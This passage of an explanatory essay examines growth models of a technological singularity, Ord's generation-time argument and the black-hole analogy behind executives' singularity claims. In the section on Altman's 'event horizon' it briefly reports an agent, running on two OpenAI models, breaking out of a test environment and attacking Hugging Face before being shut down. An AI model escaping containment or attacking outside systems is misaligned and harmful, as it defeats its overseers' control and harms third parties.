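Here t counts up to zero, where V is infinite. Long before then, the curve almost exactly follows Moore's law, so the hardware trend would give very little warning. If people working alone would double computer speed every two years, computers would be only 5% faster than the steady trend nearly nine years before the infinity. The machines' contribution to knowledge equals the people's when V is 1, which happens exactly one such doubling time, or two years, before the infinity.

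Moravec then doubted his assumption, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He weakened the link between knowledge (W) and speed (V), and was surprised by how hard it was to remove the infinity. It remained when V grew only as the square of W, and disappeared when V grew in proportion to W.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced what he called the "more confusing" earlier note. He wrote the feedback exponent as (n + 1)/n. A quantity that starts at 1 then follows

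x = (n/(n − t))^n

and becomes infinite at t = n. As n grows, the exponent falls towards 1 and the date recedes. In the limit the formula turns into e^t, since this is one of the standard definitions of the exponential function. An exponential is thus the limit of curves that blow up, with the infinity pushed endlessly far into the future. His note also finds the narrow band between exponential growth and blow-up where x ln x lies.

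### Two kinds of growth explosion

Economists drew the same distinction by asking what happens to output when machines replace workers. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, separate two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a specific date. They put Kurzweil under Type I, which fits his remark that growth rates would stay finite. They put Vinge under Type II, which is doubtful because his 1993 essay contains no growth equation and by 2005 he was saying that nothing need become infinite.

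A Type I explosion requires only that machines can do every task in the production of goods. Output is then A times K, where K is the stock of machines and A is the level of technology. If people save a fraction s of output and machines never wear out, output grows at the rate g + sA, where g is the growth rate of technology. If g is 2% a year, s is 25% and A starts at 0.2 a year, output initially grows at 7% a year. After 35 years A has doubled and output grows at 12%, and after 70 years at 22%. The growth rate keeps rising, but output remains finite at every date.

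A Type II explosion follows if the machines also do all the research. Aghion, Jones and Jones write the speed of technological progress as K A^φ, where φ measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. With everything saved, no wear and convenient units, capital grows at the speed A. The two growth rates are

for technology, (K/A) × A^φ

for capital, A/K

The product of the growth rates of capital and technology is A^φ, because K cancels. Technology must be growing faster than capital, because if the two grew equally fast, capital's growth rate would be constant while technology's was rising, a contradiction. The larger of two positive numbers is greater than the square root of their product, so technology's growth rate is above A^(φ/2). For any positive φ, technology therefore grows at least as fast as the solution to a power-law equation with an exponent above 1, and it becomes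 infinite in finite time.

Output can become infinite without full automation if tasks can substitute for each other fairly easily. Suppose machines do a share α of the work of making goods and a share β′ of research. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises capital by σ/(1 − α) per cent, where σ is the strength of technology's effect on output. A 1% rise in capital eventually raises technology by β′/(1 − φ) per cent, where φ is the strength of existing technology's effect on further research. If the product of these figures is above 1, each improvement in technology eventually leads to a larger one, and output becomes infinite. With α, β′ and φ all equal to a half, this happens when σ is above a half. The published proof had a mistake in its last step, which Jones has marked on his online copy, crediting the economist Philip Trammell with a correct proof.

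The result changes if the tasks are hard to substitute for each other, because total output then stays finite even when productivity becomes infinite in some of the tasks. Suppose all tasks matter equally, the effort going into each stays the same, and the elasticity of substitution between them (a measure of how easily more of one makes up for less of another) is one half. If productivity becomes infinite in half of the tasks, total output only doubles. If it becomes infinite in 99% of them, output increases a hundredfold.

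Aghion, Jones and Jones cite computing as a warning, because economic growth had not accelerated since the Second World War even though machines had become about 10¹¹ times faster at arithmetic. Power stations, meanwhile, had improved modestly and faced the thermodynamic limits on any heat engine. Jones returned to the point in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). He thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, and likely that "weak links" will slow the acceleration.

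Weak incentives could also keep growth from becoming infinite. If some step of each innovation still needs human researchers, and each product displaces the last almost at once, nobody can earn much from doing that step. Firms then stop paying for it, and growth tapers off.

Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* lists other outcomes that standard models allow besides the two explosions. AI could lower the growth rate, or raise it once and for all, as the Industrial Revolution did.

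### AI labour in AI research

Recent models apply the loop to AI research alone, where substitution is easier to believe in and the products are mostly software. They start from an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.68 times as fast instead of twice as fast. The exponent β, which is positive, allows for the fishing-out effect, in which ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology divides the growth rate by 1.41 with the same number of researchers.

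With a fixed number of researchers, this technology grows more slowly than any exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to a growing number of researchers.

Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing, and let AI systems do the research. The amount of AI labour is C × A, where C is the computing power devoted to it. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of researchers that the same machines can run. Substituting C × A for L gives

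dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the power-law equation with a feedback exponent of

r = 1 + λ − β

So r is above 1, and the model blows up, exactly when λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, r is 1.25 and each doubling of efficiency takes 84% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, efficiency becomes infinite after a little over six years. With λ still at 0.75, growth is exponential if β is 0.75 and slower than exponential if β is 1. Nobody can measure β well enough to tell these cases apart with confidence.

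This is Kremer's loop with AI systems in place of people. The human version stopped when richer people chose to have fewer children, but that doesn't limit how many times a program can be copied. The copies still need hardware to run on, and the model holds the amount of hardware fixed, so the number of researchers can grow only through better software.

Ord points out that in the model the number of researchers grows but their intelligence stays the same, which he calls a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would if that were more productive.

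### Rounds of improvement

These equations treat the loop as continuous, so any gain in ability speeds up research at once. In practice, a model can help build the next one only after it is finished. Ord compares this with a microphone thirty metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume climbs in steps of that length. Steps that short hardly matter, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

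Ord calls the time one trip round the loop takes its generation time. Let A_n be the ability of the system after n rounds, and let each round add an amount that depends on the ability so far:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Each round adds a finite amount, so no choice of f can make A infinite after a finite number of rounds. If f(A) = A², A grows hyperbolically in the continuous equation but as a double exponential in the number of rounds in the stepwise version. A can become infinite by a finite date only if infinitely many rounds take place before it.

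Ord's theorem follows. Write T_n for the generation time of round n. Ability becomes infinite on a definite date if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and the sum of the gains is infinite.

Ord calls the requirement that the times have a finite sum the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone completes infinitely many steps. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish by any date, so ability is still finite then. If the gains have a finite sum, ability stays below that sum even after infinitely many rounds. When the times have a finite sum and the gains do not, all the rounds finish by a definite date, and ability passes every finite level before then.

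Ability becomes infinite at a finite date only if the rounds take a finite total time and the gains have no finite total, and easily meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Suppose that one system starts with an ability of 1, takes 1/n months over its nth round and multiplies its ability A by 2^A each time. Its ability goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, at just over two months, it is a number with 620 digits. It never becomes infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. Another system also starts at 1, but takes 1/n^1.01 months over its nth round and adds only 1/n to its ability. After four rounds its ability is about 3. It does become infinite, because its rounds add up to about 100.6 months, but with a hundredth of a month to go its ability is still only about 920. Whether a model contains an infinity is therefore a poor guide to how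 fast it grows at any date that people will see.

In the stepwise version of Solomonoff's idea, computer speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In Ord's retelling, AI researchers take over the work of doubling computer speed, and the first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. In the continuous equation with the same starting pace, speed becomes infinite after only 2.9 years, because the researchers benefit from each improvement before it is complete.

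The generation time is easy to confuse with the doubling time. Suppose that each round takes a year and squares a system's ability, from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. The average doubling time is 3.6 months in the first year, 1.8 in the second and 0.9 in the third. The doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at one year, and ability is finite at every date.

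In practice, companies start new loops before earlier ones finish. Ability still cannot become infinite in a finite time if no loop can be shorter than some fixed minimum length. Ord also writes the model as a continuous equation with a delay, in which today's progress depends on the ability the system had a fixed time ago. During the next period of that length, progress depends only on abilities the system has already reached, which are finite. Ability is therefore finite at the end of that period, and the same argument applies to every later period.

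### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips would take decades, and improving pretraining (the long first stage of training a model) takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions, in seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects their gains to run out soon if nothing else improves.

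Once the generation time reaches its floor, the type of growth depends on how much each round adds. Ability grows linearly if each round adds a fixed amount and exponentially if each round adds a fixed proportion, a case Ord finds quite plausible. Growth remains super-exponential only if the proportion itself keeps rising, and even then ability does not become infinite in a finite time.

In the history he sketches, ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, ability grows exponentially again, but much faster. Finally, growth slows as ability nears a ceiling well below any limit on intelligence itself. That ceiling might come from the limits of a type of chip, of neural networks or of the training data.

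An exponential of this kind can be very fast. Suppose that a round takes six months and doubles ability, that each round is 10% shorter than the last, and that none can take less than a week. Without that minimum, ability would be infinite after five years. With it, the rounds stop shrinking after about 4.8 years, when ability has doubled 31 times and is two billion times its starting level. Ability then doubles every week, growing by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁵ a year but remaining finite. Ord warns that his result doesn't mean AI that improves AI is safe. Even a tenfold speed-up of human research, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce ten years of progress each year.

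### What measurements can settle

Ord concludes that measurements over a finite period cannot settle whether a singularity is coming. The same is true of measurements over a finite number of rounds, because the sums run over infinitely many. He would still count a feedback exponent above 1, measured over some range, as limited evidence for an explosion, and an exponent below 1 as limited evidence against one. He suggests that regulators require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

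The apparent shape of growth also depends on the scale used to measure it. Progress in computer chess looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Aghion, Jones and Jones read some indirect evidence from economic history as a sign that innovation has been getting harder on average. They distinguish two possible reasons. One is that each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can contribute, a problem that an AI system might avoid by absorbing far more knowledge than a person can. The other is that people have already found the easiest ideas, in which case AI would face the same shortage because it would not change which ideas are left to find.

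Jafari and colleagues are more confident than Ord that companies can test for runaway growth with their own records of power use, bandwidth and benchmark scores. They also propose capping electrical power, and they prove that no infinity can occur under such a cap because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The proof is sound, but the limit it sets is very high. At room temperature, a gigawatt could allow about 3 × 10²⁹ erasures a second. If a calculation takes a thousand erasures and Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is right, that is equivalent to some thirty-five billion human brains. A cap that rules out the infinity therefore still allows nearly everything people worry about. The paper also describes controls that would hold capability below a chosen level, which address the worry more directly.

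### Doublings that shrink by a tenth

AI 2027, a widely read forecast published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, includes a blow-up. In one option in its timelines, METR's time horizon grows super-exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 4/0.1, or 40 months. This growth follows the same power-law equation, with a feedback exponent of about 1.15.

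The table compares that curve with a constant doubling time of four months, starting from a horizon of 16 hours.

| Task length | Months at a constant 4 per doubling | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Working year | 28 | 21 |
| Working life | 49 | 29 |
| A million working years | 108 | 38 |
| Infinite | never | 40 |

For a working year, the two curves differ by seven months, which is within the uncertainty of the exponential forecast, but they diverge beyond that.

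The shrinking curve also depends surprisingly little on its starting point. If the present horizon were one minute instead of 16 hours, almost a thousand times shorter, the curve would reach a working year only about a year later, and the infinity would still be 40 months away. With a constant doubling time, the same change would delay the working year by 40 months. The pseudonymous blogger titotal's 2025 criticism of the forecast included this insensitivity and the curve's poor match to the horizons of earlier models. The forecasters replied, and later built the AI Futures Model, which derives the pace of progress from how far AI has automated AI research.

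A rough check against the past gives a mixed result. Going from GPT-4's 4 minutes to 16 hours took about eight doublings, over about 37 months. If the next doubling takes four months and each earlier one took longer in the same proportion, those eight would have taken 53 months. To match the actual total, the next doubling would have to take 2.8 months, and the infinity would then be 28 months away.

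The doubling time has been falling. It averaged about six months between GPT-4 and o1, a little under four between o1 and GPT-5, and three between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A hyperbola would show this pattern, but o1 was also the first OpenAI model to reason at length before answering, and that single change of method could have moved progress from one exponential to a steeper one. Four points are also too few to overturn METR's earlier finding in favour of an exponential.

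A better argument for super-exponential growth follows from the definition of the horizon. If AI ever matched skilled people at work of every length, its horizon would have no limit. An exponential is finite at every date, so the horizon would have to outgrow any exponential to get there. This argument doesn't establish when that would happen, and it could be after the horizon has exceeded the length of a working life.

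### What an infinite time horizon would mean

An infinite horizon is a coordinate singularity, like the infinite mean time between failures that Ord compares it with, and need not mean infinite ability. Suppose a system makes fatal mistakes at random, at a constant rate per hour of human task time. Its 50% horizon is then ln 2 divided by that rate, so a 16-hour horizon means about one fatal mistake every 23 hours. If the rate then falls by the same amount each month and reaches zero at month 40, the horizon is 32 hours at month 20, 160 hours at month 36 and 640 hours at month 39. It becomes infinite at month 40, although the only change in the system is a linear decline in its error rate.

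If the horizon grows exponentially, the error rate falls by a constant proportion each month and never reaches zero. Which of the two patterns AI systems will follow depends on whether their error rate can reach zero, and machines often retain a small error rate.

By METR's definition, a system's time horizon could become infinite even if the system still failed often. A model that completed 60% of tasks at every length would have no finite horizon, because its success rate would never drop to 50%.

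An infinite horizon would not by itself set off an explosion either. The horizon measures the length of tasks, not the speed of work, so Ord sees little reason why an infinite one would shorten the generation time. A blow-up in software efficiency would also have limits. Ord thinks even unlimited computing power might not help on problems whose answers cannot be checked automatically, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers.

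## The singularity and the event horizon of a black hole

In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that humanity was past the event horizon, and in July 2026 he said that it was in the singularity. Popular accounts often treat the two terms as names for one thing. In a black hole, the event horizon is a boundary that a traveller can sometimes cross without harm, and the singularity is where the traveller's path ends. (METR's time horizon has nothing to do with either.)

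### The boundary of no return

A ball thrown upwards at a distance r from the centre of a mass M gets away for good if its speed is at least √(2GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant. This escape speed rises as r shrinks, and it equals the speed of light, c, at

r_s = 2GM/c²

General relativity gives the same radius for a black hole that doesn't spin, though the derivation is different. The radius is about 3 kilometres for the mass of the Sun and 9 millimetres for the mass of the Earth. If a body's whole mass lies within this radius, the sphere at r_s is the event horizon, and no signal from inside it can reach the outside.

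The comparison with a ball is misleading in one way. A ball that is too slow to escape still rises for a while before it falls back, but nothing inside an event horizon rises at all. Physicists sometimes picture space as a river flowing inwards at c√(r_s/r), and light as a swimmer who moves at c relative to the water. At four times the horizon's radius, the river flows at half the speed of light, so a flash aimed outwards still moves outwards. At the horizon, the river flows at c and the flash stays where it is. At a quarter of the horizon's radius, the river flows at 2c and carries the flash inwards. Nothing moves through the water faster than light, so everything inside the horizon moves inwards, even the most powerful rocket.

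### The infinity that went away

The German astronomer Karl Schwarzschild worked out how gravity bends space and time around a spherical mass within weeks of Einstein publishing his equations in November 1915. In the form textbooks use, one term of his solution is divided by 1 − r_s/r. That term is infinite at the horizon, where r = r_s, so the horizon looked like a place where the theory failed.

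The factor determines how fast a clock runs for somebody who hovers at a fixed height on a rocket engine. Her clock runs at √(1 − r_s/r) times the rate of a distant clock. If she hovers at a radius 1% larger than the horizon's, this is about a tenth. At 0.01% it is a hundredth, and at the horizon it would be zero. The thrust she needs would also become infinite there. For decades physicists called this radius the "Schwarzschild singularity", so people who confuse the horizon with the singularity today are repeating a usage that was once standard. In 1939 Einstein argued that this singularity could not exist in nature.

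The infinity comes from describing the black hole from the viewpoint of people who hover, since nobody can hover at the horizon. In 1921 the French mathematician Paul Painlevé used a time variable that matches clocks falling freely from far away. With that variable the formula has no infinity at r_s. Painlevé did not see what this meant, but in 1933 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and cosmologist, recognised that the infinity came from the variables. Most physicists accepted this only after David Finkelstein in 1958 and Martin Kruskal in 1960 published variables that cover both sides of the horizon. Physicists took more than forty years to understand the point, although Hossenfelder writes on Backreaction that they did so quickly.

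Schwarzschild's infinity at the horizon is thus a coordinate singularity, which a change of variables removes. This doesn't work for the infinity at r = 0. Gravity pulls harder on the feet of someone falling feet first than on her head, and the difference, called the tidal force, stretches her. She can measure it with springs, so it doesn't depend on the choice of variables. It is finite at the horizon but grows without limit towards r = 0, so physicists call the infinity there a curvature singularity. Hossenfelder adds that the paths of falling objects end there after a finite time on their own clocks, and no equation in the theory continues them.

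### A fall into the centre of the galaxy

The black hole at the centre of our galaxy has a mass of about 4.3 million Suns, which gives its horizon a radius of 12.7 million kilometres, about eighteen times the Sun's. Suppose that an astronaut two metres tall falls into it feet first, starting from rest a long way off. (The black hole probably spins, which would alter the interior and the figures, but the calculation ignores this.)

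From a radius r, her own clock shows a remaining time of

s = (2/3)(r_s/c)(r/r_s)^(3/2)

A person falling into the black hole reaches the singularity 28 seconds after crossing the horizon, by her own clock. When she has s seconds left, the difference in acceleration between her feet and her head is 4L/(9s²), where L is her height. This difference does not depend on the black hole's mass.

| Time left on her clock | Radius (km) | Stretching, in Earth gravities |
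|---|---|---|
| 28 s (horizon) | 12.7 million | 0.0001 |
| 10 s | 6.4 million | 0.0009 |
| 1 s | 1.4 million | 0.09 |
| 0.3 s | 610,000 | 1 |
| 0.1 s | 300,000 | 9 |
| 0.01 s | 64,000 | 900 |

She feels nothing at the horizon, and little for most of the 28 seconds that follow, because the black hole is very large. The tidal force of a black hole of ten solar masses would kill her well outside its horizon, which has a radius of 30 kilometres. From the horizon, the fall to the singularity would take 66 millionths of a second.

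On the astronaut's clock, the stretching follows the power-law equation for growth with a feedback exponent of 1.5, so it becomes infinite at a definite time, when she reaches the curvature singularity. She can delay this a little by firing her engines, but no manoeuvre makes the time from the horizon to the singularity longer than 66 seconds. She cannot steer around it either, because everything inside the horizon moves towards smaller r as unavoidably as everything outside moves forward in time, so r = 0 is in her future. A reader of Hossenfelder's post said that this made the comparison with technology much better, since the singularity is then "a disaster waiting for us in the future". Hossenfelder replied that r = 0 is as good a definition of a centre as anyone could make. It is reasonable to call r = 0 the centre, but the reader was right that the astronaut meets it as a future event.

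A colleague who stays far away never sees her cross. By his clock, her remaining distance to the horizon halves about every 29 seconds once she is close. This is exponential decay, which never reaches zero, so by his clock she never arrives, although by hers she crosses at an ordinary moment. Her image also fades from his view. The frequency of the light that reaches him halves about every minute, and in less than an hour the light is far too faint and too red for any telescope to detect.

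### A boundary that depends on the future

The event horizon is the edge of the region from which no light will ever get far away, so its position depends on what happens later. Suppose a spherical shell of light, with as much energy as 4.3 million Suns, is converging on a point where someone is floating in empty space. She feels nothing, because gravity inside a hollow spherical shell is zero. When the shell is 25 million kilometres away, she switches on a torch. The first light from the torch travels outwards for 42 seconds, meets the shell just as it shrinks to a radius of 12.7 million kilometres, and stays there for good. Anything she sends even a moment later can never get out.

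So the horizon began at her position, in flat and empty space, before the black hole existed. The shell travels at the speed of light, so no warning could have reached her, and none of her instruments could have detected the horizon. Researchers who simulate colliding black holes face the same difficulty, so they locate the event horizon after the simulation has finished, by tracing light rays backwards in time from its end.

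An astronaut who falls into an existing black hole can calculate when she will cross the event horizon if she worked out the black hole's mass beforehand from the orbits of nearby stars. Her calculation assumes that nothing large falls in later. If something does, the horizon was further out than she thought, and she crossed it earlier.

### "Past the event horizon"

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 10 June 2025) opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman doesn't explain what the event horizon stands for. Fortune (2025) took it to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and Altman does describe the use of AI in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

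If the comparison with an event horizon were exact, there would be no way back, whatever engine we had and whatever anyone wanted. Altman's claim is weaker. He proposes first making AI do what people want and then distributing it widely, within limits that society would choose, which suggests that society can still choose. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI companies, objects in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that people could still switch the systems off, and that greed is the main reason they don't. One incident partly supports Marcus. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research director Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that OpenAI had still been able to shut the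 models down.

Switching off one company's models is much easier than stopping every company in every country, though, and a defender of the phrase could say that nobody can reverse the race as a whole. A ship with limited engines near a black hole is a closer comparison to this than the horizon. If the ship can add only 1% of the speed of light to its speed, it cannot escape once it is at rest within ten thousand horizon radii. For the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, that is 127 billion kilometres out, about 28 times as far as Neptune is from the Sun. A better engine would move this point of no return closer to the black hole. Anyone who claims that AI has passed such a point needs to explain what stopping would take and why nobody can supply it.

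According to the newsletter Telling the Future, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, both endorsed a call in September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the improvement of AI models. Someone who thinks we have already crossed the horizon can consistently support slowing down, just as the astronaut can use her engines to lengthen her fall from 28 seconds towards 66. But anyone who wants to slow down to leave time to turn back must believe that the horizon is still ahead.

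The absence of any sign at the horizon is the part of the comparison that best fits Altman's account. He remarks that the approach to superintelligence is so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be", which is what an astronaut would say when crossing the horizon. He had made a similar point five months earlier. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (2025) reprints his six-word story, "near the singularity; unclear which side", which he said might be about the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment happens. The story would be right for a black hole if "event horizon" replaced "singularity", because the horizon has two sides that feel alike to someone falling into a large black hole, while the singularity has no far side.

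If the crossing can't be noticed, the claim that it has happened is also weaker. If ordinary life would look the same on both sides, its ordinariness doesn't count against Altman, but nothing else he observes locally counts for him. He would need a mass measured from outside and a theory that converts it into a radius, as the astronaut has. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a growth law known well enough to extrapolate, and Ord concluded that measurements over a finite period cannot supply one. The comparison works rather well here, because whether growth will blow up, like whether a traveller has crossed a horizon, depends on things that have not happened yet.

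At Stanford in June 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted that in ten years people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). The neuroscientist Anil Seth says in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that people could identify a singularity only in hindsight. Like Kelly, he reasons that an exponential curve looks steep ahead from every point on it. Altman makes the same observation, but uses it to reassure his readers that the change will feel manageable.

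Altman also writes that "From a relativistic perspective, the singularity happens bit by bit". In relativity, the distant colleague sees the astronaut cross the event horizon endlessly slowly, but the astronaut goes from mild discomfort to destruction in the last third of a second. If people are inside the process, as Altman says, they are in the astronaut's position, and general relativity does not predict a gentle experience for them.

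### "In the singularity"

Altman made his later statement on the *Relentless* podcast, which Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) dates to 25 July. He said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, "This is the moment." Zahn's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines "singularity" for ABC News readers as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Fortune had explained "event horizon" in almost exactly the same way thirteen months earlier, so if both explanations are right, Altman has made the same announcement twice using different terms.

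Nobody can be in the singularity of a black hole, because it has no interior and no duration. An astronaut's path ends there. She can be inside the event horizon, though for no more than 66 seconds in the black hole at the center of our galaxy. The phrase "this is the moment" happens to be closer to the physics than "in the singularity", because for her the singularity is a moment, the last one.

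Musk had said the same thing in January. In a rough transcript of his interview on the *Moonshots* podcast, published by The Singju Post (2026), he says that he doesn't know what happens after the event horizon, and one of the hosts agrees that nobody can see past it. Asked next for his timeline, Musk answers, "We're in the singularity." The two remarks cannot both be true of a black hole, because anyone who has reached the singularity has already passed the horizon and seen what was behind it. In a summary by the news agency LaPresse (2026), Musk calls the singularity a point of no return similar to an event horizon. He seems to use the two terms for one idea, which may explain the contradiction. The conversation then turned to the top of a roller coaster. That image fits a commitment that nobody can undo, but not a future that nobody can see, because the riders can see the drop.

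His later statements treat the singularity as a period. Electrek (2026), which covers Tesla critically, quotes him as saying that 2026 is "the year of the Singularity". When AI agents began posting to one another on the social network Moltbook, he called it "Just the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). By late July, he supported the claim by saying that AI was already superhuman at many things, in a post quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). It is reasonable to believe in a period with early stages, which is close to Vinge's soft takeoff, but the physicist's word "singularity" adds nothing to the idea.

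In Mapping Ignorance, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney set the black hole aside and judge Altman by Vinge's 1993 essay. On their reading, a singularity requires machines that are more intelligent than people and that repeatedly improve themselves. They point out that a language model's parameters are fixed once training ends, so the model that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. This is true of a single model, but a finished model can help train its successor, so fixed parameters don't rule out a loop of self-improvement with long rounds.

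Marcus's more basic complaint is that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined the word. He tries several definitions himself, including loss of control and the merging of humans with computers, and finds that none has been met. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that in Altman's gradual version, every new ability can pass as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Such a claim is hard to test, and using a term with an exact meaning in physics makes it look more testable than it is.

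### Foothills

Hassabis chose his words more carefully, at least at first. He closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity", and told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that his team had debated the line. He then added that the singularity, as he interprets the term, "means the era that we're in". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the foothills count as part of the singularity.

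Marcus correctly calls "foothills" the safer claim. The word implies a gradual rise toward something large and visible, with the option of turning back. Nothing at a black hole's horizon corresponds to this, but the region outside the horizon resembles it. The escape speed there rises smoothly, from 10% of the speed of light at a hundred horizon radii to 50% at four, so leaving takes more energy closer in, with no sudden change at any point. Someone who thinks that AI is becoming steadily harder to reverse could use that region as an analogy without claiming that a boundary has been crossed.

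### Whether one matching feature is enough

In 2014, Hossenfelder responded on Backreaction to the claim that the technological singularity blocks our view of the future as an event horizon blocks our view of a black hole's interior. She wrote that the horizon contains no singularity and that events there are as predictable as anywhere else. Someone outside can't see in, but someone who jumps in can see the interior before dying. She also notes that the horizon defines a black hole, so if quantum effects remove the singularity, as most physicists expect, the object is still a black hole.

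She also says that none of the seventeen or so definitions of the technological singularity has anything to do with a singularity in mathematics or physics. One of her readers answered that some people do mean an equation whose solution diverges, and that the divergence marks the breakdown of a theory of progress much as r = 0 marks the breakdown of general relativity. She replied that such a divergence only means that the theory no longer applies, and that she was objecting to the word rather than the idea. The reader has the stronger argument. Solomonoff's equation for the computer science community does have a solution that becomes infinite at a finite date, and physicists also use "singularity" for the place in a black hole where the theory fails.

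The astrophysicist Piet Hut makes that last point in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017), explaining that physicists use "singularity" as shorthand for an inner core that they don't yet understand. He compares it with the early model of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the Sun. Calculations showed that such an electron would radiate away its energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, as the attraction became infinite. Nobody concluded that atoms were singularities, and within a few decades quantum theory had replaced the model. Hut treats forecasts of a technological singularity as the same mistake, but his example is Moore's law, which is exponential and so involves no division by zero.

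In *The Singularity* (1999), Stewart Brand, a founder of the Long Now Foundation, defends the metaphor without requiring the physics to match in every respect. He says that an effective metaphor hides distracting elements and reveals "properties that are hidden but essential". This is a fair account of how metaphors work, since a road can be called a bottleneck even though it isn't made of glass. Vinge's 1983 simile needed only that a person outside cannot see in, which is true of an event horizon.

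Brand imagines people at the leading edge of technology riding over the horizon into invisibility while others lag behind. This matches the physics, because light still falls in from outside, so an astronaut who has crossed the horizon can see a colleague outside, though he can no longer see her. Brand also compares the strain of rapid change to the way a black hole stretches a traveller like taffy. That happens near the singularity of any black hole, but at the horizon only if the black hole is small.

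The defence fails when someone draws a conclusion from a feature of black holes without showing that the technological singularity shares it. "We can't see past it" doesn't imply "we can't go back", and the two go together in a black hole only because of the way gravity acts on light. Altman's readers could easily take "past the event horizon" to mean that objecting is pointless, but he doesn't show that in his essay.

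Other metaphors imply less than the event horizon does. Brad Ideas' *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004) suggests a blind corner, a sharp but passable turn that nobody can see around until they reach it. Its example is the origin of language. People without language could not have understood poetry, yet nobody could name the second at which a language fit for Shakespeare arose. One commenter replied that a rapidly self-improving machine might well have a nameable moment, and imagined people looking back on the 75.8 hours in 2018 when everything changed. Another preferred a change of phase, in which part of the ice has melted and follows new rules while the rest is still solid. A thermometer would show a phase change coming, and a driver can stop before a blind corner and reverse, but the woman floating inside the shell of light has no warning and cannot turn back.

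## Whether fast growth makes the future unpredictable

Vinge argued that nobody can see past the singularity because minds cleverer than ours will create the world beyond it. In a 2001 interview reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that "the creative impetus would not be from us", so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable".

Laid out in steps, the argument is:

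1. People will create minds more intelligent than their own.
2. Those minds will then decide most of what happens.
3. Nobody can predict what a more intelligent mind will do.
4. Therefore nobody can predict anything that happens after such minds arrive.

None of these steps is about growth. Vinge's hardware trend supports only the first step, and the argument would be equally strong or weak if superhuman minds took a thousand years to arrive.

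Vinge argued mostly by analogy that we cannot predict what would follow the creation of superhuman machines. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas people can try things out in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines would run such trials faster still, and Vinge expected the result to differ from the human past as much as humans differ from other animals. But he did not think speed alone would make that much difference. He called a human-like mind running very fast only "weak superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would reach any human insight, and he expected the real strangeness to come from qualitatively better minds.

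### The writer's difficulty

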